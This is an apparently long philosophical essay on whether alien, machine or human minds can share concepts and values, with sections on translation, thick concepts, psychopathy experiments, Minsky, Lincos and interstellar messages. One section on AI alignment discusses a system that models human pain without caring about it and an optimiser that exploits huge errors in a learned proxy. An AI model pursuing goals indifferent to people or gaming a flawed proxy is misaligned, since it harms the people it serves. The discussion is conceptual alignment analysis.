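Davidson's argument against a wholly alien way of thinking starts from the idea that people share a set of concepts if their languages can be translated into each other. A wholly alien set would therefore belong to a language that was largely true but that we could not translate. Davidson denies that we can make sense of this description. Saying that the alien language organises the world differently doesn't help, because organising a closet means arranging the shirts and shoes in it, and we can begin to translate a language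 that sorts shirts and shoes. Saying that the language fits the evidence in its own way doesn't help either, because Davidson holds that fitting all possible evidence is just being true, and we have to translate a foreign sentence to say when it is true. For example, anyone who explains that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white has already translated the German into English.

Davidson also considers a chain of translators, in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian is too remote for us. He asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating anything. If the Saturnian told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood him.

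Davidson's argument may show only what humans could recognise, not what could exist. Thomas Nagel objected that people who never developed beyond the mental age of nine could not understand much of what other adults say, and that we might stand in the same relation to some cleverer species. Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, goes further and calls the weather an alien intelligence, arguing that its computations are as sophisticated as a brain's. Davidson seems to have the better case here, because nobody has found evidence that a storm believes or wants anything, and without such evidence it's unclear what calling it a mind adds. Nagel's example is harder to dismiss, because the people in it would have good reason to think the other adults were talking, even when they couldn't understand what was said.

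Both sides of this dispute expect the woman and her companion to understand each other at least on subjects like cellos and train times. Davidson accepts that translation can fail in places, as long as it succeeds nearly everywhere else. If the companion has trouble understanding anything, it will be the words people use to say what they value.

### Does charity cover wants as well as beliefs?

An interpreter who knows only what someone does cannot work out what that person believes or wants. In Davidson's essay *Expressing Evaluations*, a climber wants to see into the next valley. She can climb K1, which is easy but may not have a view of it, or K2, which is harder but certain to have one. Suppose climbing K1 and seeing the valley is worth 1 to her, and climbing K1 without seeing it is worth 0. If climbing K2 is worth 0.5, she should choose K1 only if she thinks its chance of a view is above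 50 per cent. If climbing K2 is worth 0.9, that chance must be above 90 per cent. So if she climbs K2, she may think a view from K1 is unlikely, or she may be 80 per cent sure of it but hate the thought of a wasted climb.

The economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey showed in the 1920s that many such choices can reveal the strength of a person's beliefs and desires. But Ramsey assumed that the interpreter already knows what the options are. Davidson's interpreter knows only that the speaker would rather one sentence were true than another, and not yet what either sentence means. From the pattern of these preferences, the interpreter first identifies the speaker's expression for "not both", which is enough to define "not", "and" and "or". The interpreter then works out how confident the speaker is of each sentence, and links the sentences to things like rain by watching what changes that confidence.

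This method requires very little agreement about values. Davidson says that theories like Ramsey's restrict how preferences fit together but place no limits on any particular preference. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she should prefer tea to water, but the theories would also allow her to rank water first.

Davidson nevertheless wanted more than consistency. According to *Finding Value in Davidson* (2020), he held that interpreters must apply a principle of charity to desires, much as they do to beliefs. An example of Elizabeth Anscombe's shows why. If a man says he wants a saucer of mud, but doesn't want it for anything and can't say what is good about having it, his hearers will start to doubt that they have understood him. Davidson hoped that this need for shared values would show that values are objective. *Davidson on the Objectivity of Values and Reasons* argues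 that it does not establish genuine moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. That seems right, because even if interpreters had to share some values with everyone they understood, those values might be incorrect.

It is also hard to say how many values two minds must share to understand each other. A philosophical Vulcan wants to find things out and to make itself understood, so a human could explain most of what it does. The Vulcan would have a harder time explaining why people pay to hear music that makes them weep. If it assumed that they wanted only what it wants, it would have to conclude that a concertgoer had not known what he was buying, and that explanation would fail when he bought another ticket. The Vulcan would then have to credit him with a desire it doesn't have, which Davidson's method allows. It could even work out how strong the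 desire is by comparing what he will give up for Schubert with what he will give up for dinner, though it could not work out what satisfying the desire is like.

Dunér (2014), in *Interstellar Intersubjectivity*, thinks humans could most realistically hope to share attention with extraterrestrials, meaning that both sides attend to the same thing. Understanding each other's emotions and intentions would be harder, because it takes more knowledge of the other's situation and history. Among animals on Earth, by contrast, sharing emotions seems to be the oldest of these abilities, since most mammals have it. Dunér expects extraterrestrials to have emotions because they would have evolved, but a mind that somebody built might have no emotions.

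### The talking lion

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He didn't explain the remark, and readers have taken it in different ways.

The usual explanation appeals to what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the shared activities and reactions that give words their use. People learn "sorry" by hurting each other and making up, and "promise" by relying on one another. A lion does neither, so on this reading we could not tell what its words meant. Davidson could reply that we would then have no reason to call its noises talk.

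The surrounding text suggests a milder reading. Just before mentioning the lion, Wittgenstein describes a traveller who has mastered the language of a country with entirely strange traditions but still doesn't understand its people. "We cannot find our feet with them," he writes. If the lion is like these people, we might translate every sentence it spoke and still not see why it said any of them. This reading is compatible with Davidson's view. It also fits the companion, which is in the traveller's position because it has mastered our language but may not understand people at a funeral or in a concert hall.

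Readers also disagree about whether Wittgenstein meant that each culture has its own form of life or that all humans share one. On the first reading, the Tsimane' and the Bostonians, who disagree about consonant chords, might have different forms of life. On the second, they share one, and the lion is outside it. His remark that an interpreter of an unknown language relies on the common behaviour of mankind favours the second reading. The science writer Stephen Budiansky objects that even the lion may not be as far outside it as this suggests. He thinks we probably could understand a talking lion, but talking would have changed its mind so much that it could no longer tell us about ordinary lions.

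Wittgenstein applied the idea to art in his 1938 lectures on aesthetics, telling his students that clarifying aesthetic words means describing ways of living. To explain "heartbreaking" to the companion, the woman would have to talk about partings and deathbeds as well as slow melodies. The explanation could be very long, but nothing here shows that it must fail, and a language model's training text already includes a great deal of it.

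### Following "graceful" to a new case

A more exact argument for a limit comes from John McDowell's 1981 paper "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following", which attacks the view that value judgements express attitudes instead of stating facts. Many non-cognitivists, as holders of this view are called, analysed a thick concept like "courageous" as a neutral description plus approval. McDowell says that if they are right, somebody could learn the description by itself. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, calls this person Theo. Theo watches a community from outside and notes which acts its members call courageous, but doesn't try to see why they admire those acts. If the non-cognitivist analysis is right, he should be able to predict what they will call courageous next. McDowell finds it implausible that he always could.

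His reason is that the acts may have nothing else in common. Even if Theo makes a long list and describes each item carefully in neutral terms, there may be no neutral description that fits all of them and nothing else. Philosophers now call such a concept shapeless. "Graceful" is a plausible example, since people apply it to a dancer's turn, a suspension bridge and an apology. Frank Sibley had already denied that any list of neutral features guarantees grace, and McDowell adds that a person who ignores the point of the word will not know whether it applies to a new case.

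McDowell says explicitly that Theo need not share the community's admiration, only try to make sense of it. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept", agreed that an observer can learn to anticipate how a word will be used without holding the values behind it, provided she can "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of "lewd", which would baffle someone who could not imagine the sexual morality behind it.

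Blomberg complains that nobody has clearly explained the difference between sharing a value and grasping its point. Humans seem able to grasp the point of values they don't share. An atheist can understand the word "blasphemous" by thinking of things she would hate to hear people mock. A philosophical Vulcan could think of ends it judges important, which might be enough to understand "courageous". It would have less to draw on for "graceful", because it has never enjoyed watching anything.

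McDowell offers an intuition about Theo rather than a proof, and R. M. Hare, one of the main philosophers he criticizes, did not share it. Hare imagined being a hard-bitten person who cares nothing for kindness. He saw no difficulty in predicting that people would call someone kind if that person's qualities closely resembled those they already call kind. Blomberg answers that Hare needed to show, but only assumed, that kind people resemble one another in some neutral respect.

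A different worry is that the shapelessness of "graceful" may tell us nothing special about values. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen suggests that many words that don't express values may be shapeless too. Perhaps all cases of pain, across every possible creature, have nothing in common that we could state without psychological terms. Shapelessness would still be a problem for Theo, who has to predict the next case whatever the reason for the missing pattern.

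### What the critics concede

Simon Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, accepts that some concepts, such as "funny" and "gross", are shapeless, but denies that this harms his theory. Things that people find funny may share nothing except that people laugh at them, and he sees no reason to expect more. To be consistent, he thinks, people who call one joke funny and another unfunny should worry if they can't find any difference between the two, but they needn't find a feature that all funny jokes share. He thinks that "cruel" and "courageous" do have a recognisable shape, partly because such words are easier to teach.

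This is a good defence of non-cognitivism, but it doesn't help the companion. If funny things have only a human reaction in common, a mind without that reaction has to learn about it from those who have it.

In *From thick to thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) try to break thick concepts into simpler parts. They argue that McDowell considered only the crudest kind of analysis, in which the description alone settles where the word applies. In one of the two alternatives they propose, the description is incomplete. Calling a distribution "just" then means that it is good because of some feature of how it shares things out, without specifying the feature. Two people can therefore share the concept while disagreeing about whether that feature is equality or reward for merit.

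In their second pattern, the description contains a further evaluation. Courage means accepting harm for the sake of goods that outweigh it, so to apply the word, one has to know what is worth dying for. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous because Greek civilisation was worth more than their lives. A man who refuses a robber demanding "a nickel or your life" is merely foolhardy.

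Their analysis could probably handle some aesthetic words as well, though it would replace many difficult concepts with a single difficult one, goodness. A sentimental song might be one that is bad because it is meant to evoke more feeling than its subject deserves. To tell whether a song about a lost glove is sentimental, the companion would have to judge how much feeling a lost glove deserves, and it could learn a lot about that from how people treat gloves and funerals. "Graceful" might fit the first pattern, as "good because of something about how it moves, or seems to move". But the companion would then need to know what makes movement good to watch or hear, and Kant would say it can find that out only by taking pleasure in the movement.

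Allan Gibbard's analysis, which Elstein and Hurka adapt, would make thick concepts harder for the companion to learn. Gibbard thinks that to call an act lewd is to say that it warrants a special feeling of shocked censure. If every thick concept had its own feeling, the companion would have to learn when each feeling was warranted. The only evaluative terms Elstein and Hurka need are "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong".

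These critics agree with McDowell on the point that matters most for communication. Blackburn accepts that Theo would fail with some concepts. Elstein and Hurka accept that nobody can tell where an interesting thick concept applies without making some evaluations, and argue only that these can be simple. But they add that knowing which distributions a particular community thinks good is enough to know how it uses "just". Theo could learn that as a fact about the community, and would need to make his own evaluations only to decide whether the community was right.

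### A machine that learns from examples

Engineers can now put a program in Theo's position by training it on examples without giving it any definition. According to Blomberg, Jonathan Dancy suggested in 1998 that connectionist models, which are simplified networks of nerve cells, show how a creature could learn a shapeless concept. Whether such a program would refute McDowell depends on what it learns from.

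Suppose a network receives only the positions of dancers' joints and thousands of verdicts on who is graceful, and then matches the insiders' verdicts on new dancers. Its success would be evidence that grace in dancing has a shape, even if nobody could put it into words. Väyrynen notes that shapelessness is meant to hold in principle, so a pattern that is merely too complicated for language would not make grace shapeless. But people also call apologies graceful. An apology gives the network no joints to measure, whereas a person who admires how a dancer makes something difficult look easy can see why the word fits. McDowell's claim is about extending a word to new cases in this way, so matching the verdicts on more dancers would not refute it.

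A language model would recognise the graceful apology, but it is not much like Theo, because it was trained on what insiders admire and their explanations of why. McDowell never denied that someone who took the trouble to understand these could learn the word. So neither system refutes him. The network's success would show that he can be wrong about a narrow range of cases. He would expect the language model to succeed over a wide range, if learning from text can count as making sense of an outlook.

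The language model's success with the apology doesn't show whether it infers what is graceful or only imitates insiders, because people have written about graceful apologies before. A better test would use a style that is new to everyone, such as a choreographer's work that critics call clumsy for five years and then come to see as graceful. If a model trained before the first performance defended the work straight away, with reasons that the critics later accepted, it would be making an inference. If it changed its assessment only when the critics did, it would be imitating them.

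Blackburn's idea of consistency suggests a quicker check. The tester could find two similar performances that the model has judged differently and ask it what the difference is. A model that understood the word should either name a relevant difference or withdraw one of its judgments. Many people would also do badly, so the test would need a human comparison group.

### Psychopathic offenders

People with psychopathy feel little guilt or sympathy but have heard moral words all their lives, so they offer a rough test of whether people can apply a value they don't share. Most experiments have used a distinction that young children already make, between what psychologists call moral and conventional wrongs. Children say that hitting, a moral wrong, would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class, a conventional wrong, would be fine if the teacher allowed it.

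In 1995 James Blair tested ten psychopathic men and ten other men from high-security psychiatric hospitals in England. They heard eight short stories about children misbehaving. In four, a child hurt somebody or damaged property, such as by pulling another child's hair or smashing a piano. In the other four, a child broke a convention, such as by leaving the classroom without permission. Each man said whether the act was acceptable, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would be all right if the teacher had allowed it.

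Unlike the comparison group, the psychopathic men did not distinguish between the two kinds of act. They were also less likely to explain that an act was wrong because it hurt someone. Blair had expected them to treat hitting as a mere breach of the rules, but instead they said that talking in class would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. He suggested that the men wanted to show how well they had learned the rules because they hoped to be released. If so, the experiment may have measured the impression they wanted to make rather than what they understood.

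In a 2012 experiment, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl asked 109 prisoners, with varying degrees of psychopathy, which acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them. They told the prisoners that half of the acts fit this description, so that nobody could look good by condemning everything. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they identified these acts, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did.

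The later experiment is more convincing because it had more participants and dealt with the earlier one's most obvious weakness. But it doesn't prove that psychopathic people understand morality as others do. Telling people how many items belong in each group makes sorting easier, and the acts were familiar enough that participants could have memorised the answers. McDowell's argument is about new cases, which neither experiment was designed to test. The participants also knew what being hit feels like, so they were closer to ordinary human experience than Theo.

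"Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care", a 2010 study by Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser, found that 14 psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. The experiment measured only whether the men knew right from wrong, and the evidence that they didn't care is what they had done outside the laboratory.

### Understanding a value and caring about it

The same distinction is central to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the subject, explored it in two essays and a novella in 2009. In "Sympathetic Minds", he says that humans often predict each other by using their own brains as a model. A person imagines being in someone else's place and notices how that would feel, which makes it natural to share some of the feeling. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible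 would not need to do this. It could model a person's pain as it models the weather, and correctly predict a scream without caring about the pain.

"Three Worlds Collide" describes two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious, and regard this as the core of morality. The human crew can translate what they say and follow their reasons, and is horrified because it understands them. The other species, the Super Happy People, wants to abolish suffering everywhere. They listen to the humans' reasons for keeping some pain and embarrassment in their lives, and decide to remove it anyway. They care about the humans, but not about everything the humans value. Nothing in Davidson's account of interpretation rules out such minds, although a story can't prove that they are possible.

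In "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky argues that a future shaped by a mind with most human values could still be nearly worthless if the mind lacked just one. For example, a mind that had every other human value but never got bored might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. In music, that could mean playing one perfect performance of a Schubert piece and nothing else. Yudkowsky assumes that such a mind would control the future and pursue its goal without limit. A companion that only recommends concerts might never get bored and still do little harm, because the listener would get bored and ask for something different.

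Other researchers think a good model of human values may be enough, even in a system with none of its own. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues described a robot that tries to satisfy a person's preferences and learns what they are by watching her. If she drinks coffee every morning, the robot should learn to make coffee for her, not to want coffee itself. By the same reasoning, the companion doesn't have to love Schubert to choose a good recording, as long as its goal is to please her and it knows what she likes.

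Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had already made it easier to specify an AI's goals. He said GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, so developers might use such a model's judgements to define what another system should aim for. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to act on them. They disagree less than it seems, because Barnett was talking about specifying the goal and Yudkowsky about whether training would produce a system that pursues it.

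Barnett's proposal also needs the model's judgements to remain reliable when a powerful system acts on them. Suppose a program predicts how much people will like a recording, and its errors and people's actual liking follow equally wide bell curves. If it searches millions of possible recordings for the highest prediction, the winner will on average be only half as far above the ordinary as predicted, though still very good. If a few errors are enormous, however, a wide enough search will tend to find one of those instead, perhaps a strange noise that scores better than any music. A human composer would hear the mistake at once, but a program with no likes or dislikes would have only its prediction to go by, unless somebody listened to the result.

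## Why are mathematics and science thought easier to share than art?

Adding a column of figures again in a different order will usually reveal a program's mistake without the help of a listener, but no test that simple can reveal that a melody is dull. Davidson held that two minds must agree about most things to understand each other at all, but his argument doesn't imply that numbers are the easiest place to begin. Designers of messages to extraterrestrials do think so, because they expect any species with a radio telescope to know arithmetic already. They disagree about whether to send music at all.

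### Minsky's counting machines

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), gave two reasons why minds with different origins should develop some of the same ideas. The first, which he called economics, is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals, and to remember procedures that worked. A creature that took in each scene as a single whole would never see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) subsets of features, and Minsky thought only something like the concept of an object makes some of them predictable.

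His second principle, sparseness, is that there are few simple ideas to find. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow wrote down small computer programs one after another and looked at what they did. The programs were Turing machines, imaginary devices that move along a tape, reading and rewriting one symbol at a time according to a short table of rules. Of the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting were all, in effect, counting, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer.

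Minsky called these A-machines. He expected B-machines, which do something similar but not identical, to turn up eventually. But even the simplest would be so complicated that a growing mind would find many A-machines first.

There are few short rule tables. If a machine uses two symbols, its table has two rows for each internal state. Each row specifies which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next, with stopping as an extra option. A machine with one state has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to fill each row, which makes 8² = 64 possible machines. With two states there are 12⁴ = 20,736, and with three there are 16⁶, or nearly 17 million. Two searchers who both start with the simplest machines will therefore come across the same ones, even if they never meet.

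Sparseness also explains why nobody can alter arithmetic slightly. Suppose someone tries to leave out the number 4. Then 2 + 2 has to equal something else, say 5. That makes 5 an even number, so 7 and 9 become even too, and 5 + 5 needs a new answer. Once she has repaired everything, she has only renamed the old numbers. If she instead decides that 139 and 145 are the same number, subtracting 139 from both gives 0 = 6, so 4 + 5 = 3. This system is consistent and useful to mathematicians, but a farmer couldn't count sheep with it, because it doesn't distinguish six sheep from none.

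As a schoolboy, Minsky spent days trying to invent numbers with a third sign besides plus and minus, but every attempt either broke the rules of arithmetic or left the numbers without signs. He explains that a small set of rules has a vast number of consequences, and there are far too few small sets of rules for every slightly different set of consequences to have its own. If the consequences are changed slightly, there is usually no small set of rules that produces them.

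Minsky called his own arguments very weak. Turing machines work on strings of symbols, so it may be unsurprising that the first interesting thing they do is lengthen a string. Evolution works on bodies and nerve cells, where something else might come first. The point about rigidity is stronger because it doesn't depend on the order in which anyone finds things.

### Where sparseness fails

Minsky conceded that "at some point sparseness has to fail", because complicated things can vary in all kinds of ways. Art varies in this way almost everywhere. If Schubert had written the G that Leonard Meyer expected in the Octet theme instead of an A, the theme would still be a tune, though perhaps a less poignant one. A melody of eight notes, each chosen from 12 pitches, has 8 × 11 = 88 variants that differ from it by a single note, and none of them involves a contradiction. Two species that both invented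 melody would be very unlikely to write the same melodies, or to judge the 88 variants in the same way.

The simplest parts of music might be exceptions. Sparseness would roughly predict the simple rhythms that Jacoby and colleagues found in every group, though the groups could also share these rhythms because they all have human arms.

Minsky's list of ideas that may be nearly universal includes utility, or how much an outcome is worth to an agent. He would therefore expect an alien to understand that one result can be better than another, and a philosophical Vulcan understands this too. The concept of "heartbreaking" is much more complicated because it depends on how humans become attached to each other, lose each other and behave afterwards, all of which could have evolved differently.

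### Do numbers come from the human body?

The linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez argue that we can't assume every intelligent being would share our mathematics. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), they call this assumption part of the "romance" of mathematics. They argue that people build mathematical ideas from bodily experience through metaphor, such as thinking of numbers as points on a line and of adding as putting things on a pile. Nobody can check without using human ideas whether theorems are true independently of any mind, so Lakoff and Núñez put the burden of proof on those who say they are. A review in American Scientist (2001) found that the book succeeded to a considerable extent as a study of human concepts, but that serious mathematical errors marred it.

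They may be right about how people come to understand addition. But Minsky's argument requires only that anything searching among simple procedures will find counting early, whether or not numbers exist outside all minds. It might start from piles of stones or from pulses in a nerve. Piles are not peculiar to humans, since any animal that stores food has to deal with them. In a comment on the website Edge, written while the book was still in progress, Lakoff agreed that pi is not an arbitrary construction that could have turned out differently.

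His best examples of choice come from more advanced mathematics. A set can't contain itself if we think of sets as containers. But some mathematicians think of sets as points joined by arrows, and an arrow can lead back to the point it started from, so a set can contain itself. An alien might know only the second kind of set. A human who learned the alien's rules could still agree with it about everything that follows from them, which would settle the matter, whereas learning which chords another people prefers settles much less.

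### From beeps to "good" and "bad"

In 1960 Hans Freudenthal, a mathematician at Utrecht, published Lincos, a language for radio messages to beings who know none of our languages and to whom we can't show anything. It was meant to progress from numbers to people in a single course of lessons. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part II* (2026), a history of the project, points out that this reverses ordinary teaching, because Freudenthal assumed that his pupils would know the mathematics but not the teacher's language.

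Some Lincos signals show what they mean. Three beeps stand for the number three, and a long beep followed by a number teaches the word for a second. No signal could show grief this way. If Kivy is right that sad music resembles the way sad people move, a slow, sinking melody might come close, but only for a listener who has seen sad people.

Even a first lesson in arithmetic can be ambiguous. In *Towards a Cosmic Language* (1980), Freudenthal considers sending four dots, an unknown word, two dots, a second unknown word and six dots. The obvious reading is 4 + 2 = 6, but the first word could also mean "equals" and the second "subtracted from", since 4 equals 2 subtracted from 6. This is a simple case of Quine's "gavagai" problem, in which the same evidence fits more than one translation. Freudenthal's solution was to teach one word at a time, starting with lines such as "four dots equals four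 dots". A receiver could still suppose that the word for "plus" means something else above a million. Minsky argues that the stranger meaning will almost certainly be more complicated, so both sides will think of the simple one first.

Freudenthal moved on from sums to variables, logic and fractions. He used fractions like 1/3, whose decimal form never ends, to teach "and so on", the term he considered the key to all mathematics.

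Narens, in *Surmising Cognitive Universals for Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, doubts that an alien would need that idea. He describes a system of algebra for the real numbers that can add, multiply and compare any particular whole numbers. For example, it can prove that 2 × 3 = 6 in this form:

(1 + 1) × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1

Yet no formula in the system defines the set of whole numbers. Alfred Tarski proved that the system decides every one of its sentences. If it could define the whole numbers, it would contain enough arithmetic for Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, and some sentences would be undecided. A civilisation might therefore calculate well enough to build rockets without any concept of "all whole numbers" or "prime number". Narens prefers to begin with geometry and continuous quantities, because anyone who builds equipment must know how a rigid part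 keeps its shape as it moves.

This shows that such a civilisation is possible, not that it is likely. Its members would have to write 1 + 1 + 1 without ever wondering about adding another 1, though Minsky's first interesting machines did nothing but keep adding 1. The objection also doesn't affect most of the early lessons. For example, a receiver can check that 7 has no smaller factors except 1 without having a concept of all the primes.

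Numbers provide no words for what people do, so Freudenthal next wrote conversations between characters with names like Ha and Hi. At this stage the characters have no bodies and can only talk about mathematics, so they set each other problems. He also needed words for "right" and "wrong", because he couldn't show only good actions.

Bassi's *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* gives an example from the 1960 book. One character asks another which number gives 10 when multiplied by 4. The second answers 10/4, and the first says "Mal". The second tries 1/4 and gets "Mal" again, then 5/2 and gets "Ben". The words can't mean "false" and "true", because 10/4 is correct. The first character disapproves of 10/4 because it isn't in its lowest terms.

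At this point the lesson starts to depend on what somebody wants. A philosophical Vulcan could follow it by taking "Ben" to mean "meets the requirement", since requiring simplified fractions doesn't take feelings. But the receiver has to guess the requirement, because arithmetic doesn't determine it. On another planet, 10/4 might be the better answer because it keeps both numbers from the question.

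Later lessons introduce wishing, promising and politeness, along with games in which the loser pays a forfeit. Minsky thought that sparseness applied even to these small social scenes. That is plausible for a game like matching pennies, which has so few rules that many species might invent it, but less so for politeness, which varies even between human societies.

By the end of the chapter, Freudenthal thought he could convey some of the emotional background to behaviour. In his most ambitious example, Ha asks Ho to forget a remark he may have overheard. Ho promises to try, but says people find it harder to forget things when they want to. A receiver without emotions could learn this as a fact about human memory and still not see why anyone would want to forget. Bassi notes that receivers would need humanlike mental states and a humanlike experience of communication. This is a mild assumption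 for teaching arithmetic, but for Ho's remark it comes close to assuming what Freudenthal was trying to teach.

### The Cosmic Call

The Cosmic Call avoided this difficulty by leaving feelings out of its lessons. A transmitter at Evpatoria in Crimea sent the message towards nine stars, four in 1999 and five in 2003. The message began with a primer by the Canadian scientists Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas. Smithsonian magazine's *Annotated Cosmic Call Primer* explains it page by page.

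Page 1 of Dutil and Dumas's message shows numbers in three ways, as dots, in binary and in new symbols for our ordinary digits, and then lists the primes up to 89. Page 2 defines addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and gives 1/0 as "undetermined". Exponents come next, followed by equations with an unknown and then geometry. Page 6 introduces physics with a drawing of a hydrogen atom and gives the mass of a proton as 1,836 times that of an electron. That ratio is the same in any system of units, so a physicist who had never heard of a kilogram could recognise it.

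Receivers can also use the physics to correct the senders. *A message to the aliens, part 23/23 (wat)* (2015), from a series of blog posts about the primer, lists several mistakes, including one in the definition of the kilogram. The primer gives 12 kilograms as the mass of about 6.02 × 10²⁵ carbon atoms, which is ten times too few. But the same page gives the masses of the proton and neutron in kilograms. A carbon atom has six of each, so its mass should be about 2.0 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, and a careful receiver would notice that 6.02 × 10²⁵ such atoms come to only 1.2 kilograms. If a copying error had changed Schubert's A to a G, the receiver would have had no such reason to suspect it.

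Pages 15 and 16 of the primer show a man and a woman and give facts such as their height, mass and lifespan. A receiver would learn that humans can hear sounds between 20 and 20,000 vibrations a second, but not that they like some of these sounds better than others. The last page has questions for receivers about their bodies, planet, mathematics and physics, but none about what they enjoy, because the primer has no symbol for liking. Drawings, videos and songs followed the primer, and receivers would have to work out for themselves what the songs were for.

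### One world, but perhaps not one science

Even physics may be harder to share than these designers hoped. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argues that science depends on the bodies and cultures of those who do it, so we might not be able to understand alien science. According to *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*, aliens who studied our world would probably divide it into different subjects and describe it with different concepts. Blind creatures in a dark ocean, for example, might know much more than we do about currents but have no astronomy.

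Carl Sagan, the astronomer behind several early messages, was more hopeful. The Marginalian's *We Are Singing Stardust* (2014) quotes his argument that different species should gradually converge because they all have to deal with the same physics and chemistry. Rescher can fairly reply that people who face the same world may still ask different questions about it. But his objection is somewhat weaker for radio messages, because a species that knew nothing about radio waves would never receive one.

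Two sciences with different concepts can also make the same prediction. Suppose the ocean-dwellers predict the time of a high tide from the currents, and we predict the same time from the position of the moon. If the tide arrives then, each side has a reason to take the other's theory seriously, even if it can't yet understand it. Critics who disagree about a new sonata have no comparable test, except perhaps the opinion of later critics. Rescher's objection would matter more if aliens had no interest in explaining tides. Literary Hub's *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* raises the possibility that even technologically advanced aliens might not do physics or want to discuss it.

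People who share mathematics may still be unable to read a message written in it. According to Nautilus, Sagan once gave a sample message to eminent scientists at a party, and they couldn't work it out. European scholars who tried to read Maya hieroglyphs through mathematics and astronomy made little progress until they related the glyphs to the spoken language. These cases suggest that sharing arithmetic does little to help people understand the other things they want to say to each other. They don't show that arithmetic itself is limited to particular groups, since the scientists at the party presumably knew all the mathematics they needed.

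### Whether to send music

In 1977 NASA launched two Voyager spacecraft, each carrying a gold-plated record with pictures, greetings and nearly 90 minutes of music. Carl Sagan, who led the team that compiled the record, said that earlier messages had covered what humans perceive and how they think but left out what they feel. He called music "at least a creditable attempt to convey human emotions". He also valued it for its mathematical quality, which he hoped would be recognisable anywhere.

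These reasons depend on different abilities in the listener. A being that measured the frequencies on the record could find simple ratios between them without noticing any emotion. Rehding writes in *Earth's Greatest Hits* that to hear the music more fully, aliens would need sight to follow the instructions, hearing, something like hands, and the skill to build a record player. They would then need a feeling for rhythm and phrase and the capacity to respond emotionally. Sagan imagined an advanced civilisation comparing our music with a library of music from many planets and deducing a great deal about us, which it could do without enjoying any of the music.

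The team found it hard to agree on what to send, and would have had less to discuss if it had been choosing prime numbers. They debated whether Bob Dylan's songs would still be good if nobody understood the words, and whether to include recordings by alleged Nazi sympathisers. When Ann Druyan, one of Sagan's collaborators, couldn't find a recording of a particular Indian raga, the expert who had recommended it refused to name a second choice. The folklorist Alan Lomax called rock and roll too adolescent for the record, according to Popular Science. Sagan replied, "There are a lot of adolescents on the planet," and the team included Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode".

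The astronomer Phil Plait, in *Monalien Lisa*, thinks sending art is a bad way to make contact because its meaning varies from person to person, and scholars still argue about cave paintings made by our own species. He would send mathematics instead. Moskowitz (2010), in *If Aliens Exist, They Will Probably Love Bach*, reports a case for sending art from a conference on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Douglas Vakoch, who worked on interstellar messages at the SETI Institute, said that any civilisation we reach is likely to be much older than ours, so we probably can't teach it any science. Art might convey what being human is like, although he doubted that the civilisation would understand.

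Plait and Vakoch could both be right, because a message is easiest to understand when its recipient already knows what it says. For anyone who can read it, "2 + 2 = 4" has a surprisal of nearly zero, in the sense used earlier for chords, so it makes a good first lesson but tells the recipient nothing new. "Johnny B. Goode" contains a lot that no alien could have predicted, which would also make it hard for an alien to understand. Which one to send depends on whether the senders mainly want to get a reply or to describe themselves.

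Vakoch suggested art based on mathematical patterns as a compromise, and Pierre Schwob, the creator of a classical music website, proposed Bach's *Goldberg Variations*. Every third variation up to the 27th is a canon, in which one part copies another, and the distance in pitch between the two parts grows by one step with each canon. An alien could discover this scheme from the notes alone. Schwob said that any civilisation would also find the piece extraordinarily beautiful, but then admitted that we have no idea what aliens would appreciate. The admission is more convincing than the claim. A dull composer could follow the same scheme, so discovering it would not show an alien what people admire in the piece.

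In 2001 the Russian scientist Aleksandr Zaitsev organised the broadcast of several tunes, including the "Ode to Joy", played on the theremin, an electronic instrument whose nearly pure tone rarely occurs in nature. Aliens who detected the broadcast could at least tell that somebody had sent it on purpose. The philosopher Tomislav Janović, quoted in Nautilus, expects first contact to be like this, with aliens sensing by empathy that we mean something long before they can interpret what we mean. A receiver without emotions might lack that kind of empathy, but it could reach the same conclusion by calculating how unlikely such a tone is to occur naturally. It would then know that the "Ode to Joy" was sent deliberately, but not understand the emotion the music expresses.

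### Do separate AI systems arrive at the same ideas?

Researchers can't test Minsky's prediction on aliens, but they can compare AI systems that have learned separately. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as AI models become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways. One reason it gives, which resembles Minsky's sparseness principle, is that the more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer ways of representing the world will work for all of them.

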